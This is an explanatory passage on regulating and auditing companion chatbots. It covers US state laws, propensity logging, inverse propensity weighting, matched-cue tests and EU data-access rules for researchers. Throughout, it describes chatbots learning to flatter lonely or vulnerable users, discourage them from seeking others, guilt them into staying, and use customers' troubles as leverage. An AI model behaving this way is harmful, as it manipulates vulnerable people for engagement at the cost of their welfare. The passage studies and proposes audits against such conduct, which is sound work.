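American states have mostly regulated chatbots by listing what chatbots must or must not do. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 chatbot laws signed by the end of July 2026, out of about 100 bills introduced that year. Two states had acted earlier, including New York, whose 2025 law requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

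California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must not produce sexually explicit material, must disclose that it isn't human, and must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Seven other states have modelled proposals on SB 243, and some state proposals also limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors.

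These rules apply however a chatbot came to behave as it does, so an operator without a crisis protocol can't excuse itself by saying the chatbot learned from its users. But the rules mainly cover recognisable dangers such as suicidal messages, and the clingy reply in the companion app contains none of those. The app could remind a lonely adult that it is software, show a crisis line when required, and still tell them that nobody else understands them.

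Many of the laws and bills exempt customer-service chatbots, although Jiang and colleagues saw most models use customers' troubles as leverage in that role. Laws limited to products sold as companions can also fail to cover general chatbots that people use as companions. In a British survey cited by JCOTS, 79 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, and their preferred one was ChatGPT.

A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have addressed the problem more directly by requiring large operators to identify users who were becoming emotionally dependent and reduce the risk to them. Operators would have faced penalties of up to $50,000 per violation for each day. The duty would have applied whether or not the chatbot's designers intended the dependence. The legislature sent the bill for study instead of passing it.

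JCOTS recommends that Virginia try again, and notes that chatbot design can cause harm even when developers don't intend it. It proposes, among other things, a default chatbot with limited sycophancy and a ban on manipulative features that make it harder to end a chat. The ban would cover a farewell that makes users feel guilty for leaving, whether an employee wrote it or the system learned it from users' reactions.

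Several states have taken chatbot companies to court, but the cases that JCOTS describes rest mainly on other laws. Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that had posed as a psychiatrist, and Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over allegedly deceptive trade practices. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how companies test companion chatbots. As of August 2026, Congress had not enacted a chatbot law, but the House had passed a bill with disclosure and break-reminder rules similar to California's.

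State attorneys general are responsible for most enforcement of the new laws, but JCOTS warns that they often lack the staff. There is also no technical agency to define "reasonable efforts" for a system that changes with use. Companies may argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, which the First Amendment protects from many kinds of government restriction.

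## How can exploration be audited?

An auditor needs records of what an app did to tell whether it has learned to flatter lonely people, and someone has to save those records at the time. The source code isn't enough because it contains a reward and an exploration rule, while the flattery is learned from data and can change with the next update.

### What to record

An auditor needs six records for every decision. The examples are from the invented companion app.

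| Record | Example | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A message about a lonely week, sent at 11:40 pm | See who got which treatment |
| Action | The clingy reply, B | See what the system did |
| Propensity | B had a 2.5 percent chance | Separate a reply's effect from the system's reasons for choosing it |
| Model version | Version number and random seed | Rerun the decision |
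| Feedback | Thumbs-up | See what the system learned from |
| Later welfare | Mood the next day | Tell approval from benefit |

Digital health researchers know how easily such records get lost. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from HeartSteps, an app whose algorithm decides five times a day whether to suggest some exercise. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates. Nobody logged the estimates, and the true counts later overwrote them, so researchers could not reconstruct how the algorithm had made particular decisions. A companion app that stored only each user's latest profile would lose evidence in the same way, and an auditor in June couldn't tell whether the late-night flag had been on when the app chose a reply in March.

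A log is good evidence only if it accurately records what the system did. After each update in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials, researchers recalculated the algorithm's parameters from the stored data and checked that they matched the logs. When the MiWaves team fixed a bug that had given the algorithm the wrong time of day, they gave the corrected software a new version number so that an analyst could match every decision to the code that produced it. A regulator could ask a company for both the parameter checks and the version records.

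Propensities are simple to record for a bandit that picks from five notifications, but harder to record for a chatbot. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each of 100 tokens had a 70 percent chance, the reply had a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion, which is useless for comparisons. Sorting replies into kinds, such as honest and clingy, makes more sense. An auditor who has the saved model version can give it the same context a thousand times and count the clingy replies.

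That count has to include any selection among drafts. Suppose 10 percent of drafts are clingy, and the app writes four and shows the one its reward model scores highest. If the reward model scores clingy drafts above the others, the user sees a clingy reply 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34 percent of the time.

### Estimating what another policy would have done

Suppose the companion app has 200 conversations with vulnerable users, half on calm evenings and half on bad ones. It tends to send the clingy reply, B, on bad evenings. The next day, it asks each person whether they feel all right.

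| Evening | Reply | Propensity | Times sent | Felt all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | A | 80% | 80 | 72 |
| Calm | B | 20% | 20 | 16 |
| Bad | A | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| Bad | B | 80% | 80 | 24 |

After the honest reply, A, 82 percent felt all right, compared with 40 percent after B. But much of that 42-point gap exists because the app sent B mainly to people who were already having a bad evening. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this. It estimates the average outcome under a different policy as

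(1 / n) × sum of [outcome × new policy's probability of the action / recorded propensity]

where n is the number of decisions in the log. An honest reply on a bad evening had a one in five chance, so it counts five times, standing in for the bad evenings on which the app sent B instead. The estimates are

always A: (72 / 0.8 + 10 / 0.2) / 200 = 70 percent

always B: (16 / 0.2 + 24 / 0.8) / 200 = 55 percent

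So B does harm, but the difference is 15 points, not 42. Under the app's actual policy, 61 percent felt all right. Capping B at 5 percent would have raised this to about 69 percent, and the auditor can calculate that without testing the new policy on anyone.

Meta's study of unhappy teenagers could not separate the effect of the posts from the reasons the teenagers saw them. Weighting the data can separate the two if the system chose what to show partly at random and recorded the probability of each choice. The audit also has to measure users' welfare rather than their approval.

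The method works only if every action the new policy could take had some chance of being chosen under the old one. Upper confidence bound rules don't choose actions at random, so each action's propensity is either 0 or 1, and auditors can't tell from the log what would have happened if the system had chosen differently.

Effects that build up over time are harder still to measure, because the auditor has to multiply the propensities of all the decisions in a sequence. If the app picks between A and B with equal odds each evening, only one user in 16,384 gets 14 honest evenings in a row, and the auditor would have to use that user to represent all the others.

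### Why a small group needs so much data

An estimate of what would happen if everyone got A depends entirely on the occasions when the app sent A. If about 70 percent of vulnerable users feel all right after A, measuring that share to within 5 points, with 95 percent confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 323 answers

from vulnerable users who got A. The table shows how much data the app has to collect to get them, assuming as before that vulnerable users make up 2 percent of a million daily interactions and that 5 percent of people answer the next-day question.

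| Propensity of A for vulnerable users | Answers needed from vulnerable users | Interactions needed in all | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 650 | 650,000 | 15 hours |
| 2.5% | 12,900 | 12.9 million | 13 days |
| 0.1% | 323,000 | 323 million | 11 months |

The middle row shows the app with ε at 5 percent, after it has learned to flatter vulnerable users. An efficient explorer such as Thompson sampling can end up closer to the bottom row. A system that settles on one reply more efficiently leaves less data in its log about the alternatives.

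Large weights also make an estimate unstable when propensities vary. A thousand answers with a weight of 1 each and a single answer with a weight of 1,000 give about as much information as four equally weighted answers, because the single answer determines half the result. Auditors can cap the weights to steady the estimate, but capping biases it by underweighting the rare cases that matter most here.

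### Changing one cue at a time

An auditor who can query the model can run a matched-cue test instead of waiting for rare users to turn up. The auditor sends two versions of a message that differ only in a possible sign of vulnerability, generates many replies to each, and compares how often the replies are harmful. For a single message, about 200 replies to each version are enough to distinguish a 20 percent rate of harmful replies from a 10 percent rate. A thorough test would use many messages, in case one has an odd effect.

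Williams and colleagues did this with the restaurant owner's character notes and exposed harm that standard benchmarks had missed. Jiang and colleagues did the same with customers' money trouble.

The tester still has to know which cue to change. Someone with access to the logs can search for candidates by training a simple model on all the user data available to the system to predict which users get harmful replies. If favourite colour is a strong predictor, a matched-cue test can check whether the system actually responds to it.

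The test has to count a specific behavior, such as discouraging the user from calling a friend, because a difference between the two versions is not harmful in itself. For example, a good chatbot should answer a bereaved person differently from someone planning a holiday. The people who judge the replies should not know which version produced them.

### Following the difference through training

A single matched-cue test can't show where a habit came from, because the model may have had it from the start. Running the same test on every saved version can help show when the habit appeared. Suppose an early version gives clingy replies 2 percent of the time with or without the cue. Five updates later, it gives them 30 percent of the time with the cue and 3 percent without it. If one user in fifty shows the cue, the overall rate has risen only from 2 to about 3.5 percent, while the difference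 between the two conditions has grown from zero to 27 points.

This would show that something in the five updates taught the model to treat the two groups differently, but not that user feedback did it. OpenAI had this problem with the GPT-4o update, which changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of feedback, a company has to train versions that differ only in how much weight they give it. Han and colleagues had three such versions at Meta, but they did not report a matched-cue test, which could have shown whether training on hearts changed how the assistant treats lonely people.

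### Simulated users with a planted weakness

Some cues appear only over several messages, so fixed prompts won't reveal every learned tactic. Auditors can also test the chatbot with simulated users that react to what it writes. Besides testing the finished model, auditors can run the entire learning process on simulated users.

Digital health researchers do something similar before a trial. Ghosh and colleagues recommend building a "digital twin" of the participants from records of earlier deployments, then varying how strongly people respond, how their behaviour drifts and how much data goes missing. For a safety audit, the company could give 2 percent of the simulated users a known weakness and check whether the monitoring system raises an alarm before the learner discovers it. The auditor knows the simulated users' true outcomes, so the same run can also check whether the weighted estimates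 from the log are accurate.

Passing a test provides evidence only about the weaknesses that someone thought to include in it. *PRISM-X* found that simulated users also differ from real ones in ways that matter here.

### Test accounts and donated histories

Outsiders who can't get saved model versions can open accounts and change one thing at a time. Mosnar and colleagues also ran a pair of TikTok accounts that behaved identically, to measure how much two feeds differ by chance, and repeated some tests with fresh accounts. An audit of a companion app would need the same precautions, because random sampling can make a chatbot give two identical users different replies. Results also go out of date quickly, as the changes on TikTok showed.

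Donated histories show how a system treats real people, although the auditor can't control what those people do. Vombatkere and colleagues didn't have propensities, the probabilities that TikTok would choose each video, so they devised a partial substitute called a personalisation score. They took a video from one person's feed, placed it at the same point in other people's histories, and counted how often it would get the same label ("explored" or "exploited"). The score helps to show how specific a recommendation was to one person, but not how likely TikTok was to choose it.

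### An audit of 47,000 chatbot turns

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside audit of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users. It covers about 47,000 messages, counting those from both users and chatbots.

| Chatbot | Source | Users | Conversations | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Four-week study | 110 | 386 | 14,386 |
| Character.AI | Donated by users | 47 | 98 | 6,304 |
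| Replika | Donated by users | 45 | 47 | 26,492 |

The researchers sorted users' messages into five categories: distress with an outside cause, such as a pet's death; distress from within, such as persistent anxiety; requests for help with a personal problem; strong beliefs about the world; and messages with no sign of vulnerability. They sorted the replies into seven: pushback, boundary-setting or referral to outside help; expressions of care; practical advice; follow-up questions; validation of feelings; agreement with a belief; and everything else.

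A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled all the messages. On a sample, it agreed with two of the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other. But it missed around two thirds of the replies they labelled as pushback, boundary-setting or referral, so the study undercounts these.

Chu and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and produces a policy. The inverse method starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For each kind of user message s and reply a, the model has a value Q(s, a), which combines the inferred reward for that reply with the rewards expected later in the conversation. The probability of each reply is then proportional to

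e^Q(s, a)

so a reply whose value is 0.7 higher than another's is about twice as likely. For data the model had not seen, this predicted replies about as well as smoothed counts of how often each reply followed each kind of message. Its advantage was in rare situations, where simple counts are unreliable.

GPT-4.1, Replika and Character.AI all mainly gave practical advice when users asked for help, but they differed when users were distressed. When the distress came from within, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions, and Character.AI had no dominant response.

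### Changes over four weeks and with psychological risk

Only the GPT-4.1 study followed people over time. Participants talked weekly to the chatbot, which remembered earlier sessions. When distress had an internal cause, the estimated chance of a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. It fell by 6.5 points a week when the cause was external.

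Pushback, boundary-setting and referral in response to distress from within rose by a combined 3.7 points a week. Across all GPT-4.1 conversations, boundary-setting accounted for 55 percent of the increase in such replies, referral for 37 percent and pushback for 8 percent. This breakdown is uncertain because the first week contained only 21 of these replies.

Chu and colleagues checked the decline in questions by counting replies directly. The decline remained for distress with an outside cause but was no longer statistically significant for distress from within (p = 0.109). They found no sign that users had begun to send a different mix of messages, though what users wrote within each category may have changed.

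They interpret the decline as gradual disengagement, because questions can help people work through a problem instead of dwelling on it. Other explanations are more benign. A chatbot that remembers someone has less to ask, and a person who is distressed every week may need a referral. The analysis doesn't link the change to how participants felt afterwards.

The drift also doesn't look like a tactic learned from engagement. Eshuijs and colleagues found that questions earned higher ratings, so training on approval should produce more of them. Chu and colleagues don't describe any training on participants' reactions, and the chatbot's growing memory is a more likely cause.

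The comparison by psychological risk used questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness. When high-risk users mentioned distress with an outside cause, GPT-4.1 was 27 points less likely to ask a follow-up question than it was with low-risk users. Replika was 26 points more likely to ask high-risk users a follow-up question when their distress came from within, and it was also less likely to agree with their beliefs. Character.AI's responses to distress did not differ significantly between the two groups.

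These differences are weak evidence of targeting. High-risk users may write differently, and the researchers did not match them with low-risk users who had sent the same messages. The researchers made 518 comparisons between groups and call the results exploratory. Only five differences remained significant after their strictest statistical correction, and those concerned the subject of the conversation, not psychological risk.

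### What this method can't recover

Chu and colleagues state several other limits. The Character.AI conversations involved 112 different characters, whose instructions the researchers could not see, so the chatbot's responses may look scattered because they combine many characters that each respond consistently. The Replika sample included only 12 conversations with users who had a weak bond with the chatbot. Differences between the products may also come from how the two sets of conversations were collected.

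The model assumes that the chatbot's next reply depends only on the category of the user's latest message. A simple alternative that also used the chatbot's previous reply predicted the next one correctly 5 to 18 percentage points more often. Chu and colleagues therefore claim only to estimate short-term tendencies.

The inferred reward is a mathematical summary of behaviour. It doesn't show what the company trained the chatbot for, because many training objectives, system instructions and safety filters could produce the same replies. The subtitle on Chu and colleagues' page at their institute, *What AI Companions Optimize for in Vulnerable Conversations*, overstates what the method can show, and the full paper states that transcripts can't reveal a training objective.

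The method also cannot detect exploration. Suppose a chatbot asks a follow-up question in 30 percent of its replies to distressed users. It might ask at random, with a 30 percent chance each time, or it might always ask in the morning and never at night. The transcripts could show the same frequency in both cases, but only the first chatbot is choosing at random. Even random choices count as exploration only if the company learns from users' reactions to them.

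### Watching the algorithm while it runs

An audit after the fact comes too late for people the system has already harmed. Live monitoring, which the Oralytics and MiWaves trials used, can catch problems sooner. Some of the faults it caught in those trials also show what a company's records need to include.

The 2024 version of *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, by Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, describes in detail the checks used to monitor Oralytics and MiWaves. In MiWaves, software checked message counts and probabilities and emailed staff if something was wrong. The Oralytics team had less time to build such a system, so staff did these checks by hand.

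Every morning, the Oralytics algorithm drew up a 70-day schedule that each participant's phone could use if the connection failed. The algorithm crashed twice, and the phones used their latest stored schedules. Trella and colleagues report that the algorithm used current information to make the first day's choices and partly outdated information for the next two weeks, and made later choices at random with even odds. An analyst who didn't know which choices came from an old schedule would use the wrong propensities and get the wrong weights.

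On another day, staff noticed that only a few participants had prompts scheduled on their phones. The algorithm had worked correctly, but another program had sent blank schedules to some phones before the algorithm finished. The log has to record what people received as well as what the algorithm chose.

As more people joined Oralytics, the algorithm also made so many data requests that another part of the system stopped responding to the requests. In MiWaves, data was missing when people changed time zones and missed a check-in. This affected fewer than 3 percent of decisions, so the team excluded those decisions from learning instead of fixing the problem during the trial.

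An algorithm can pass all of these checks and still optimize for a poor goal. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial to help people with high blood pressure eat less salt. Its algorithm was meant to send reminders when a person was likely to open the app within 30 minutes. It could do that perfectly without reducing anyone's salt intake, so the trial has to measure salt intake separately.

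A companion app could include an alarm that monitors how it treats particular groups. Once the invented app has learned to flatter vulnerable users, the share of its replies to them that are clingy rises from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. Checking twenty replies to flagged users would be enough to reveal this, while measuring the effect on their welfare takes about two weeks. The alarm requires a reliable way to recognise clingy replies, and someone must choose in advance which groups to monitor.

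### What insiders and outsiders can see

Most of these tests depend on information that only the company has.

| What an auditor wants to know | Company | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How likely was this action? | Can log the propensity | Can only estimate it from repeated tests |
| What counted as reward? | Knows the training settings | Has to rely on what the company discloses |
| Did an update change the behaviour? | Can test saved versions | Has to test before and after |
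| How are vulnerable users doing? | Has to ask them | Has to recruit and ask them |

The last row is the exception because companies have no special access to people's well-being, and researchers may be better placed to ask about it. Chu and colleagues had participants' depression, anxiety and loneliness scores, which an app's logs would not normally contain. The most informative audit would combine such scores with the company's propensities.

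### What access EU law gives researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to some data from the largest platforms and search engines. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the two main routes to this data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or to assess whether a company's measures against those risks are adequate. Under Article 40(12), researchers without that vetting, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface.

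The second route is of little use for auditing a chatbot, because other people's conversations are private. A request for propensities or saved model versions would have to go through the first. Some researchers already have access through that route, including the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which is using it to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

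ChatGPT now falls at least partly under these rules. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Act's extra duties for the largest services.

The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear how far the duties cover ordinary chat, where people are more likely to discuss loneliness or grief. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess chat as a "related system", because the Act requires companies to consider systems connected to the designated service. If regulators reject that argument, researchers could find it much harder to get data on emotional conversations. Article 40 would not require smaller companion apps to provide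 access.

Companies may also dispute what researchers can ask for. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that the law never defines "data" and that platforms tend to interpret it as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Aggregated data would be nearly useless for inverse propensity weighting, which needs a separate record of each decision. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a September 2026 conference, describes the access that Article 40 provides as helpful but imperfect.

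The largest services must also publish their risk assessments and outside auditors' reports. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call these documents legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. They have built a searchable library of them. The reports and assessments can show which risks a company says it has examined, so a researcher could check whether the company mentions learning from vulnerable users' reactions and then request the underlying records.

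That request will achieve little if the records don't exist. A company that never saved its propensities may be able to recalculate them from old model versions and complete records of context, but not if it has deleted those too.
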